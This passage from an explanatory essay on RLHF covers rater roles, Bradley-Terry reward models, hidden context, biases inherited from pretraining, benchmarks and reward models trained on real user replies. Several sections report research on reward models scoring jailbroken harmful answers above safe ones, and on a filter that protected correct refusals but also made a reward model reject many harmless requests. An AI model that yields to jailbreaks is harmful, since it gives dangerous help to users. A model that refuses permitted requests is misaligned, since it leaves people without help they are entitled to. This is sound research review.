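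Raters whose role is *extension* try to answer as the designers would. The designers should therefore hire raters who think like them and ask those raters questions such as which answer best fits company policy. They can check the raters' answers against labels they have written themselves. They can also treat disagreement between raters as noise and keep only the winning answer. InstructGPT is one of Coyne's main examples of this role. Project Lily looks like another, since its contractors compare replies with the behaviour OpenAI expects.

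The standard in this role is whatever the designers think. In 2020, for example, Stiennon and others, whom Coyne also quotes, defined their "ground-truth task" as producing short summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". Most raters know the designers' views only from a written guide, so their ratings are ground truth only about the guide. If OpenAI had written a guide that put warmth above candour, contractors would have given A the higher score. They would have agreed with each other and with OpenAI's own labels, and every check would have come out well, because none of the checks tests whether the guide is right about what people value. Where a guide contradicts itself, contractors have no correct rating to give.

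Coyne doesn't think this discredits extension. A company has some right to decide how its product talks, and if it makes the decisions itself, it stays responsible for the harm they cause. But outsiders can't always tell who decided. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five developers. All the developers aimed at helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but it was often unclear who had chosen these aims. The developers also rarely specified which aim should take priority when they conflict, though a rater choosing between two responses would need to know that.

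Raters can instead provide *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Whether the café's profit forecast is sound is a question of fact, so the developer should hire people who understand leases and ask whether, given what they know, the forecast holds. Agreement between raters is a useful check, since people tracking the same fact should converge on it. Majority voting also makes sense, for a reason Condorcet gave in the eighteenth century. If each rater is right 70% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of 11 raters is right about 92% of the time. But if they are in a hurry and only 40% of them notice the rent clause, a majority of 11 is right only about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

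How much bluntness people will tolerate from an adviser is a question about a community. The developer can recruit a representative sample, or people who are good at judging what others think, and ask whether most people would find B too harsh. Agreement between raters is no longer a sign of quality, because if the community is divided, good evidence will show the division. The developer should then keep the percentages rather than reduce them to a single verdict.

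In a 2022 project that Coyne counts as evidence, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and didn't screen them for agreement. Coyne adds that a developer using raters to spot harms needs a wide range of people more than an exact cross-section, because those who would suffer a harm are often the ones who can foresee it. Someone who has lost their savings on a restaurant might notice a danger in Answer A that an accountant would miss.

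Evidence is sometimes hard to tell from extension. Glaese and others at DeepMind asked raters whether a reply broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Coyne counts this as evidence, since a reply either offers financial advice or it doesn't. But A and B would probably both break that rule. Even if the raters were right every time, their judgements wouldn't show how frank a chatbot should be about the café, because whoever wrote the rule had already decided that the chatbot shouldn't advise the user at all.

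Raters with *authority* settle a question instead of reporting on it. Coyne compares them to a small legislature whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree. Their authority depends on who they are, so they must be a random or representative group of the public, and the developer must agree, at least implicitly, to accept their decisions. The developer might ask them whether a chatbot should be allowed to praise a plan like this one. It would be a mistake to check their answers against the designers' labels or to expect the raters to agree with each other. Majority rule is a natural way to combine their votes, but it needs a further argument about fairness, particularly if the same minority keeps losing.

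Coyne argues that people who work for a company could have authority over it, just as independent agencies supervise the governments that set them up. A developer could choose the questions and the voting rule and then not interfere. That is possible in principle. But the contractors on Project Lily, some of whom OpenAI finds through a recruitment firm, follow OpenAI's guides and are not a representative sample of the public, so their ratings are not a decision by the public.

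If ten raters compare the two answers to the café question and seven prefer A, the conclusion the developer should draw depends entirely on the role.

| Role of the ten raters | What a vote of 7 to 3 for A means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension, where the designers prefer B | Seven raters have misunderstood the guide. | Overrule them and make the guide clearer. |
| Evidence about whether the forecast is sound | Most of the raters probably missed the rent clause. | Read the lease, or hire people who will. |
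| Evidence about what people want from an adviser | Somewhere between 40% and 90% of people like them would prefer A. | Ask more people, and keep the percentage. |
| Authority | The group has chosen A. | Train the chatbot to prefer A, even if the designers think this is a mistake. |

### Assigning a role to each question

Coyne thinks many developers mix these roles without noticing. Extension and authority can't be combined, because raters' authority depends on their independence, which they lose if designers choose them for their agreement or overrule them when they differ. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. We accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because the court chose the jurors at random. Extension and evidence usually conflict, but not if the designers want the chatbot to be as frank as most users would like. Raters who know what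 users like are then also the best people to carry out the designers' wishes.

A developer who mixes raters' roles carelessly may defeat their own purpose. If a company recruits people to report their community's standards and then drops those who disagree with its staff, it discards some of the evidence it paid for. Coyne finds milder cases in well-known projects. InstructGPT's researchers screened applicants for agreement with themselves, but also asked them how well they could recognise speech that different groups would find sensitive, which matters more if the raters are supposed to know something the researchers don't. Anthropic's researchers let their raters interpret "harmless" for themselves, but discussed hard cases with them in an online channel and so mixed in some of their own opinions.

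Raters may also not know which role they have. InstructGPT's contractors had instructions to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A contractor comparing two answers could reasonably wonder whether "harmless" meant harmless in OpenAI's opinion, their own or most people's. If raters interpret the word differently, the reward model learns from answers to different questions. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters in these projects often agree so little, though raters can be inconsistent, or hand the work to a chatbot, even when the question is clear.

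He worries most about companies misdescribing their ratings to the public. A company might present its chatbot's behaviour as the judgement of experts or of ordinary people, when its own staff wrote the guide, chose raters who agreed with it and corrected the rest. If the chatbot then does harm, part of the blame seems to fall on the raters, although the company made nearly all the decisions.

Coyne proposes that developers stop asking raters for one overall verdict and instead divide what they want judged into separate dimensions, each with its own role, raters, questions and checks. In the café example, judging whether the answer is right about the rent would require evidence about a fact, and judging whether its wording is insulting would require evidence about a community. Whether ChatGPT should sound cheerful or neutral is a matter of style, which Coyne would mostly leave to the company.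 How strongly it should press someone who has already made up their mind is a more difficult question, because reasonable people disagree about it and no independent standard seems to settle it. In such cases he allows either extension or authority, and favours authority when the decision affects many people. Cox puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million, which is a fairly strong reason not to leave this decision to OpenAI's staff.

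This would take more computing than current practice, though Coyne cites some experimental support for rating each aspect separately. It also requires developers to decide what kind of question they are asking, and they may disagree about that too. Someone who believes there is a moral fact about how candid an adviser should be would want to hire the wisest raters available, whether or not they represent anyone. The dimensions are also not always independent, since whether a warning is too harsh depends partly on how bad the rent clause is.

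The developer still has to combine the dimensions into a single reward to train on. If B scores well for accuracy and badly for kindness, someone must decide how much each counts. Coyne acknowledges that his proposal doesn't settle this. He points out that developers who ask for one overall verdict already weigh the dimensions against each other without saying how, and he suggests treating the weights as another question for which a developer has to choose a role.

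## The reward model: what it keeps and loses of the ratings

Reinforcement learning needs that single reward for every answer the policy produces, and raters can't supply it fast enough. If a training run generates eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts, one person spending two minutes on each answer would need about 13 years of full-time work to rate them all. The policy also changes throughout the run, so even a larger team couldn't rate its later answers in advance. Developers have raters judge a sample of answers and use the reward model for the rest. From then on, an answer counts as good if the reward model gives it a high score, and the raters' opinions affect training only through that score.

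### Why the model might be better than its raters

Raters sometimes click on the wrong answer or get distracted. A reward model's only input is the prompt and the answer, so it cannot predict slips that have nothing to do with the text. It can only learn the overall tendency across many ratings. If everyone prefers answer B to answer A but one click in ten is a slip, 90% of the ratings favour B, and the model learns to give B the higher score.

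A reward model also gives the same text the same score every time. If people scored answers during training, an answer's reward would depend partly on who read it and how late in the day they read it. Developers can test the model on thousands of invented answers, too many for a human rater to score without tiring.

The reward model's input doesn't include who gave each rating or whether it was a mistake, so the model ignores both. If a rater marks down Answer A because she once lost her savings on a restaurant, her rating looks the same as a wrong click. Whether pooling ratings from different raters is a good idea depends on how much of their disagreement is error.

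### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe it as the standard approach. It assumes that every answer has a strength, *s*, and that the odds of A beating B are *s*ᴬ to *s*ᴮ. The probability that a rater picks A is then *s*ᴬ / (*s*ᴬ + *s*ᴮ). Strengths have to be positive, so it is convenient to write each one as exp(*r*), where the score *r* can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*r*ᴬ) gives the Bradley-Terry model:

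P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)))

This is the noisy-choice formula from the example of the phone and the novel, with two options and *b* set to 1. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as 103 and 102.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs one number. They show it pairs of answers that raters have compared and adjust it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise a *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater made:

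loss = ln(1 + exp(−(*r* of the chosen answer − *r* of the rejected answer)))

If the model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69 whichever one the rater picks. If it scores A higher by 2, the loss is 0.13 when the rater picks A and 2.13 when the rater picks B, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

Now suppose 60% of raters choose A in the savings example. If *d* is A's lead over B, the average loss is 0.6 × ln(1 + exp(−*d*)) + 0.4 × ln(1 + exp(*d*)). Its slope with respect to *d* is the model's predicted probability for A minus 0.6, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts 60%, which happens at *d* = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

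A developer seldom has enough ratings of one pair to see a 60% majority. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual practice is to collect one judgement per pair. If the only rater chose A, the loss for that pair keeps falling as A's lead grows, and there is no sign in that rating that four people in ten would have disagreed. The model can learn about the disagreement only from similar pairs where other raters chose the franker answer.

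### What a single score discards

A reward gap of 0.41 between responses A and B can describe very different groups of raters. Every rater might pick A six times out of ten, or 60% of raters might always pick A while 40% always pick B.

It also doesn't measure how much the choice matters to anyone. Suppose the raters are typical users, and the 60% who choose A would each gain 1 unit from getting A instead of B, because they enjoy the encouragement. The other 40% would each gain 3 units from getting B, because the warning would save them from a bad investment. Averaged over everybody, the gain from A is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the gain from B is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. B is better on average, but A has the higher score, so reinforcement learning will push the chatbot towards A. If the 40% gained only half a unit each, the ratings would be the same, but the average gain from B would be 0.2 and A would be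 better.

This calculation assumes that a unit of gain for one person equals a unit for another. Some economists and philosophers reject such comparisons. People's choices don't supply a common unit either, as the example of the two housemates showed. Anyone who rejects these comparisons can't say that B is better on average, but they also can't defend the reward model's score as a measure of how much good an answer does overall.

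*Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that researchers have left open what a pooled score measures when a prompt has several acceptable answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) had already answered part of this question in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define *hidden context* as anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input, including who the rater is, what they know, what kind of mistakes they make and how they understood the instructions.

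In one hypothetical example, a chatbot helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The developer trains the chatbot on customers' feedback, and it learns to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most students but badly hurts the few who need the grant. If the developer had recorded each student's income and given it to the reward model, the model could have learned to score the same information differently depending on income.

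Siththaranjan and his co-authors proved that when context is hidden, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is an answer's average share of the vote against all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each answer any score. The Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but with three it can rank an answer above one that most raters prefer to it.

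Suppose the developer adds Answer C, which points out the same flaw in the café plan but insults the user. The 60% who like A best prefer B to C. The other 40% like B best but prefer C to A, because they'd rather hear a rude warning than none.

| Answer | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which praises the plan | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
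| B, which points out the flaw | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C, which does so insultingly | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B. Adding a second, clumsier piece of praise instead could have increased A's lead. The ranking of A and B therefore depends partly on which other answers were in the pool, which is hard to justify if the score is supposed to represent people's values.

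This rule also lets raters gain by lying. If the 60% who want A claimed to prefer the insulting answer to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50% and A would win. Most paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooled scores generally rank answers by their average value to people if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently. This supports the case for averaging out slips. The condition fails for the Pell Grant and the café plan, where one answer matters far more to some people than to others. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, however many it has, because comparisons don't show how much people gain, as with the 40% who might gain 3 units or half a unit.

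They don't claim that averages are always better. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme likes and dislikes, which hurts the students who need the grant, but a developer who always served whoever felt most strongly could end up serving fanatics.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on the public ratings from Anthropic's 2022 project. Raters judged about half of the pairs on helpfulness and the rest on harmlessness, but a model trained on all of them gets no label showing which standard applies to which pair. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful response above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for a model trained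 on both. However, the harmlessness model matched raters' choice of the more helpful answer only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Pooling the two standards created a model that often let helpfulness outweigh harm, though nobody had decided that it should. This supports Coyne's proposal to ask raters about each dimension separately, because the developer would then have to choose the weights openly.

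### Learning things that developers didn't intend

A reward model learns whatever features of an answer help predict the ratings. If the answers raters choose also tend to be well written, good writing will raise the score, and a bad answer may score higher because it is well written.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with the same Anthropic ratings of 160,800 pairs. They examined two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained with these ratings and one without. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for the two intended features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and for 17 others that a model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence and a positive tone. They then estimated how many points each feature added to an answer's score if the others stayed the same.

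Before the reward model was trained on the ratings, harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points; afterwards, it raised the score by 2.09. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore mostly had the intended effect, but the remaining eloquence bonus is still large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it means that 69% of raters would be expected to prefer the more eloquent of two answers that differ only in eloquence. That prediction might be correct, in which case the model is accurate and the problem is whether the ratings are valid.

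The trained model still gave the higher score to the answer that the rater had rejected in 26% of pairs, compared with 43% for the earlier model. In 8% of pairs, the earlier model had agreed with the rater and the later one didn't. A model that averages out raters' mistakes should disagree with some of their ratings, and Revel and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When GPT-4 Turbo preferred one answer, it agreed with the rater 86% of the time if both reward models had agreed with the rater, but only 34% of the time if both had disagreed. The raters may have made mistakes in the latter cases, or language models may share preferences that people don't have, which no comparison between language models can rule out. GPT-4 Turbo also had no preference on 73% of pairs, and when the researchers read some of the pairs, they often couldn't tell the answers apart either.

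In a further test, another language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs to change the tone but keep the meaning. The reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. When rewriting made the preferred answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the other answer rose by about 13%, and making the rejected answer more positive had nearly the same effect. These changes are small, but they favour answers like A, because it is easier to sound cheerful when praising a plan than when explaining what is wrong with it.

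### Values left over from pretraining

Other influences on a reward model's scores don't come from the ratings. The underlying language model learns from a vast amount of text before it learns anything from raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this earlier learning in the scores.

They studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same ratings.

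To check whether this was a fluke, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with two broad kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love". Llama-based reward models ranked the agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as we'd expect if the scores reflected something like values rather than a tendency to score certain words highly. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models assigned to these words before they were turned into reward models.

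They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical ratings and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. It was smaller with more ratings and largely disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons or more. But for models based on Qwen, a third family of language models, 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap with either of the others. In a pair of models that other researchers had trained with a different method, the gap was still striking after more than 630,000 comparisons.

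One-word answers are very different from advice about a café. Christian and colleagues cite earlier tests that found similar patterns in answers of up to about nine words or word pieces, but this is weak evidence that the bias extends beyond single words. They also tested only a few kinds of value. They do show that two developers can buy the same ratings, follow the same procedure and end up with different standards because they started from different language models. Pretraining also affects the finished chatbot twice, since the policy starts from a pretrained model and then learns from scores influenced by another pretrained model.

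### Where people disagree

If a reward model loses information about disagreement, its scores should match people's views less well where people are divided. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with unusually many ratings per answer. The study took 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 15 answers to each from language models. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5. Twenty-five people also compared the answers in each of 500 pairs.

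The researchers then compared the average human ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores tracked the ratings considerably less well when answers divided people or when people rated them about equally. Some of this drop would occur with any scoring system, because when people think all the answers are about equally good, there are few real differences to track and chance has more influence on the averages. But Jiang and colleagues point out that reward models often give quite different scores to answers that people consider equally good. In training, the policy then learns to produce the higher-scoring kind, even though people had no preference for it.

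Padmakumar and colleagues found a similar weakness in a popular reward model from OpenAssistant. They sorted 150 pairs of answers by whether the prompt had one correct answer, such as the capital of France, or several, such as the best season of the year. The correlation between the model's predictions and people's preferences was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for the others, where 1 would be a perfect match. The study was small and measured people's preferences indirectly, by having three annotators guess how ten people would divide between the two answers.

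### What a high benchmark score shows

Developers usually test reward models on benchmarks. One such benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, most of them questions that real people asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so guessing would succeed on 25% of them. The best model in the 2025 paper averaged 84.1%.

Malik and colleagues chose correct answers that they could justify without appealing to taste. For mathematics, they checked the solutions. For instructions such as answering without the letter "u", a program checked whether the answer complied. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate. For safety, they were deliberately cautious where users might disagree about what a chatbot should do. A benchmark like this could include an answer that misreported the café's rent, but it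 probably couldn't include a choice between A and B, because both might be accurate about everything they mention.

One part of the benchmark uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. This is a useful check against arbitrary preferences, but it doesn't test questions where people care which of the acceptable answers they get.

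Within these limits, a developer who wants to filter out wrong answers can learn a lot from the benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers that a language model had written to problems in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and how well its picks did was 0.87.

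The benchmark score was a much weaker guide to results from reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot with 17 different reward models, those with very low scores gave worse results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 gave similar ones. Some top-scoring reward models hardly improved the chatbot, mainly because they started from a different version of the underlying language model than the chatbot did. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models on the first version of RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after training.

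Christian and colleagues' findings show another limit of benchmarks. The reward models that favoured love and those that favoured freedom all ranked near the top of the original RewardBench, so a developer who chose between them by score would have been choosing between different values without knowing it.

### Predicting a range of judgements

Since the trouble comes from reducing many judgements to one number, an obvious remedy is to have the reward model predict several. Padmakumar and colleagues tried a more modest change, keeping the single score but making the training depend on how much people were likely to disagree. They had a language model judge each pair ten times and required a larger gap in scores when its verdicts were unanimous than when they were split. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 on the others. This method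 is cheap because it needs no new raters, but it relies on ten verdicts from one language model to stand in for the opinions of ten people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a distribution of values for each answer. One version outputs an average and a spread. If people disagree about an answer, the spread should be wide, and collecting more ratings should not narrow it, because the disagreement is real. When the model was trained only on Anthropic's helpfulness ratings, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted value. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone and 53% for the two sets combined. The drop indicated that something was missing from the model's input, even though nothing in the training data identified the two standards raters were using.

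Detecting disagreement didn't by itself make the model safer. Another version predicts a probability for each of several possible values. When the researchers ranked responses by the average of these predictions, the harmful response to a jailbreak scored higher in 32.1% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model. They reduced this to 13.4% by ranking responses by a very pessimistic estimate, the value that a response had only a predicted 1% chance of falling below. Agreement with raters about helpfulness was then 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%. The pessimistic estimate works because it gives a low score to any response that might be rated very badly, including a jailbroken response that is helpful but harmful.

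The proof that comparisons can't reveal average values also applies to distributions. In the version with an average and a spread, the chance of A beating B depends on the gap between the averages divided by the combined spread. A 60% majority fixes this ratio at about 0.25, but a gap of 1 with a spread of 4 fits as well as a gap of 10 with a spread of 40. We had the same problem with the phone and the novel, where the observer could learn only the product of *b* and the gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that models of this kind have no unique solution, and that in one earlier study they performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. Its method adds rough labels, such as good, normal or bad, to the comparisons.

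An average and a spread also describe a distribution with a single peak, which is wrong when raters split into two camps. Suppose 60% of raters give Answer A a 6 on a seven-point scale and 40% give it a 2. The average is 4.4, and a curve that peaks there would make 4.4 the most likely score, though no rater gave it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a technique from image generators. Its model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt and the answer, until a score remains. Different noise can lead to a different score, so running the model many times produces a distribution that can have several peaks.

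Wang and colleagues compared the results with repeated human ratings and found that the distributions had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more. Their model did as well as or better than comparable reward models on five benchmarks, and using it in reinforcement learning improved the resulting chatbot. For ratings that consist only of comparisons, however, they had to invent training scores, always placing the chosen answer the same distance above the rejected one. A model can't learn from these scores how strongly anybody felt, so more informative ratings would help. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers can use repeated judgements to estimate whether people disagree because the question is ambiguous, because some raters are always stricter or because groups have different views. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies a similar idea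 to language models that act as raters, training them to predict the full range of human judgements.

Developers have to turn even a perfect distribution of ratings back into one number before reinforcement learning can use it. Wang and colleagues mostly take the average. If every rater gives Answer B a 4, and Answer A averages 4.4 but gets a 2 from four raters in ten, the average rule picks A. A pessimistic rule, which gives more weight to low ratings, picks B. Pessimism seems clearly right for jailbreaks. For ordinary advice, it would often favour bland answers that nobody minds over answers that most people find excellent, and developers can't work out from the ratings how much blandness to accept.

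## The case for data from real use

A contractor who rates ChatGPT's advice about a café has to guess what the user wanted. The user knows, and may correct the chatbot in their next message if it misunderstood. Developers of popular chatbots receive large numbers of these messages, along with other evidence of how people used the answers, without having to hire anyone.

### Why users might be the best judges

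The user with the café plan brought their own problem. They know things that the prompt leaves out, such as whether they have already signed the lease and how badly they would miss the money. They will also live with the result, which was a main argument for learning from people's choices. Developers can't learn how a chatbot should behave from most everyday choices, but they can learn from how users react to its answers. A few users may even return two years later to ask how to close a café, which gives developers evidence of how the plan turned out that no rater could provide.

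Users are also the people the system is meant to serve, and InstructGPT's contractors were not typical of them. A developer who learns from use does not need to recruit a panel of contractors, and gets more evidence as more people use the system.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that ratings record what annotators think in an artificial situation at a single moment, while users' messages arise during a real task, change as people's needs change, and can contain a correction or an explanation as well as a verdict. To see how often users give such feedback, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% were opening requests and 40% moved on to something new. Another 27% retried the request with feedback, 5% repeated it without feedback,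 and 1% expressed praise or satisfaction.

In one of their methods, a language model uses the user's next message to rewrite an answer the user wasn't happy with, and is then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. Ten people compared the trained model's answers with those of the model it started from, and preferred the trained model's 73% of the time. But this depended heavily on a filter. Jin and colleagues used a reward model of the usual kind to discard rewrites that scored worse than the original, along with other low-quality data. With the filter, the model's win rate on real users' requests rose by 23.4 points, and without it by only 2.5.

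The complaints also didn't always match the answers. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Meta's Llama. A user who had asked ChatGPT for more figures might therefore appear to be complaining about a Llama answer that already had plenty.

### What each signal assumes

Users leave many kinds of evidence besides their messages. A developer who uses any of it to judge an answer has to assume something about why the user acted as they did.

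| Signal | Usual reading | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user thought the answer was good or bad. | The user is judging the advice and not whether the news was welcome. |
| Choice between two answers | The chosen answer is better. | The user read both, and didn't just click to get on with the conversation. |
| Follow-up message | A correction means the answer failed, and thanks mean that it worked. | The correction isn't a change of mind, and the thanks aren't just politeness. |
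| Edit | The user's version is better than the model's. | The user noticed what was wrong, and would want the same changes next time. |
| Abandonment | The user gave up. | The user didn't leave because they had what they needed. |
| Return visit | Earlier answers were useful. | The user didn't return out of habit, or because the earlier advice went wrong. |
| Reading behaviour | People read more of an answer they like. | They aren't rereading because it is confusing. |

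These are assumptions about *b*, the reliability of people's choices in the noisy-choice formula. It is plausibly positive when people choose between two answers, but a developer may not even know its sign for abandonment. A user who leaves after reading Answer B, which points out the flaw in the plan, might have gone to phone the landlord about the rent or to look for a more encouraging chatbot.

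Edits seem more informative, because the user does some work and shows what they wanted instead. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research that inferred writers' preferences from their edits to a model's drafts. But an edit is evidence only about what the user noticed. Someone who softens the tone of a business plan and leaves the profit forecast alone hasn't endorsed the forecast.

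Follow-up messages are the most studied signal, but they are hard to interpret. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback, such as rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same messages, it chose the right category only 49% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other fairly well, so the model accounted for much of the difficulty.

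### How WildReward learns from replies

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on users' replies, with no comparisons by raters. They started with English and Chinese conversations from WildChat and removed those that involved images, outside tools or very short requests. A language model called gpt-oss-120b then read each request, the answer and the user's next message, and sorted the message into one of five levels of satisfaction:

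- *Explicit rejection*, where the user dismisses the answer or is frustrated with it.
- *Error correction*, where the user points out a mistake or a forgotten instruction.
- *Neutral ambiguity*, where the user's attitude is unclear.
- *Positive engagement*, where the user builds on the answer with evident interest.
- *Explicit satisfaction*, where the user thanks the model or reports that the problem is solved.

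The model's instructions were to choose the neutral level unless the evidence was strong. This matters because most replies aren't verdicts. In a preliminary sample of 10,000, about 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

Peng and colleagues then looked for hidden approval among the neutral replies. If a user had clearly liked an answer within two turns of a neutral reply, and the two messages were about similar things, they counted the neutral reply as positive too. This added about 12,300 positive examples, or 29% more. They checked 20 of these by hand and thought that 90% were right. The assumption is reasonable for conversations that are going well, but a user who liked the menu an assistant wrote for a café may not like the budget it wrote next.

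The instructions also let the labelling model use its own assessment of the answer when the user's message was unclear. The model could label the message as positive if the answer looked very good, or as a rejection if the answer looked misleading or unsafe. These labels record a language model's assessment, but the dataset presents them as users' reactions.

Complaints about refusals caused a different problem. Users may sincerely complain when a chatbot declines to help with something dangerous, and a reward model that learns from those complaints will learn to penalise correct refusals. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find these cases and fixed about 572 of them, roughly 0.3% of the final dataset. Their smaller reward model preferred a correct refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time when trained with this step, compared with 28.5% without it. However, the step also reduced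 the model's accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right one, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

The researchers were surely right not to let users vote for dangerous answers. But to justify this, they had to rely on a language model's judgement of which requests are harmful rather than on users' reactions, so users are not the ground truth on this question.

After dropping the replies that were still neutral, Peng and colleagues had about 186,000 examples at four levels, numbered 1 to 4. Their reward model estimates the probability that a user's satisfaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, which learns only how far apart two answers are, this model learns from single answers. Its scores are supposed to mean the same thing for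 a café plan as for a poem.

The researchers compared the larger version of WildReward with eight reward models of the kind that developers usually train on comparisons.

| Test | WildReward | Range of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 84.8–95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy questions | 83.5% | 70.5–92.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard questions | 69.7% | 42.1–62.8% |
| PPE, finding correct answers | 65.6% | 60.6–64.4% |
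| PPE, matching human preferences | 62.5% | 59.2–64.6% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 59.7–70.2% |

WildReward did best on the hard questions in RM-Bench, which test whether a model picks the accurate answer when length and style favour the wrong one. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, while a less attentive judge might reward them. That would be an advantage of learning from people who have a stake in the answer. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because WildReward was built on Qwen3 and none of the models it was compared with were. WildReward was also only average at predicting which answers people prefer, which a record of values ought to do especially well.

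In a further test, WildReward predicted users' reactions in unseen conversations better than the models trained on ratings did. Before the test, two of the researchers removed complaints that seemed to express a personal preference rather than a fault in the answer. This makes sense for measuring quality, but a model meant to learn what people value would need to learn some of those preferences.

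*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Kongsilp had a different language model label reactions from the dataset behind WildReward and allowed it to call a reaction unclear. It did so for about half of them, even though Peng and colleagues had already removed the replies they considered neutral.

### Whether complaints contain useful information

A complaint shows that an answer failed, and its content may show how to improve the next one. Liu and colleagues tested whether that content helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for answers that users had complained about. In one condition it was given only the original request, and in the other it was also given the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the replacements, using 20,000 conversations per condition.

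The results of training on WildChat conversations, shown in the table, depended on the test. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote for the test, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers to both.

| Model and test | Replacements written without the complaint | Replacements written with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
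| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
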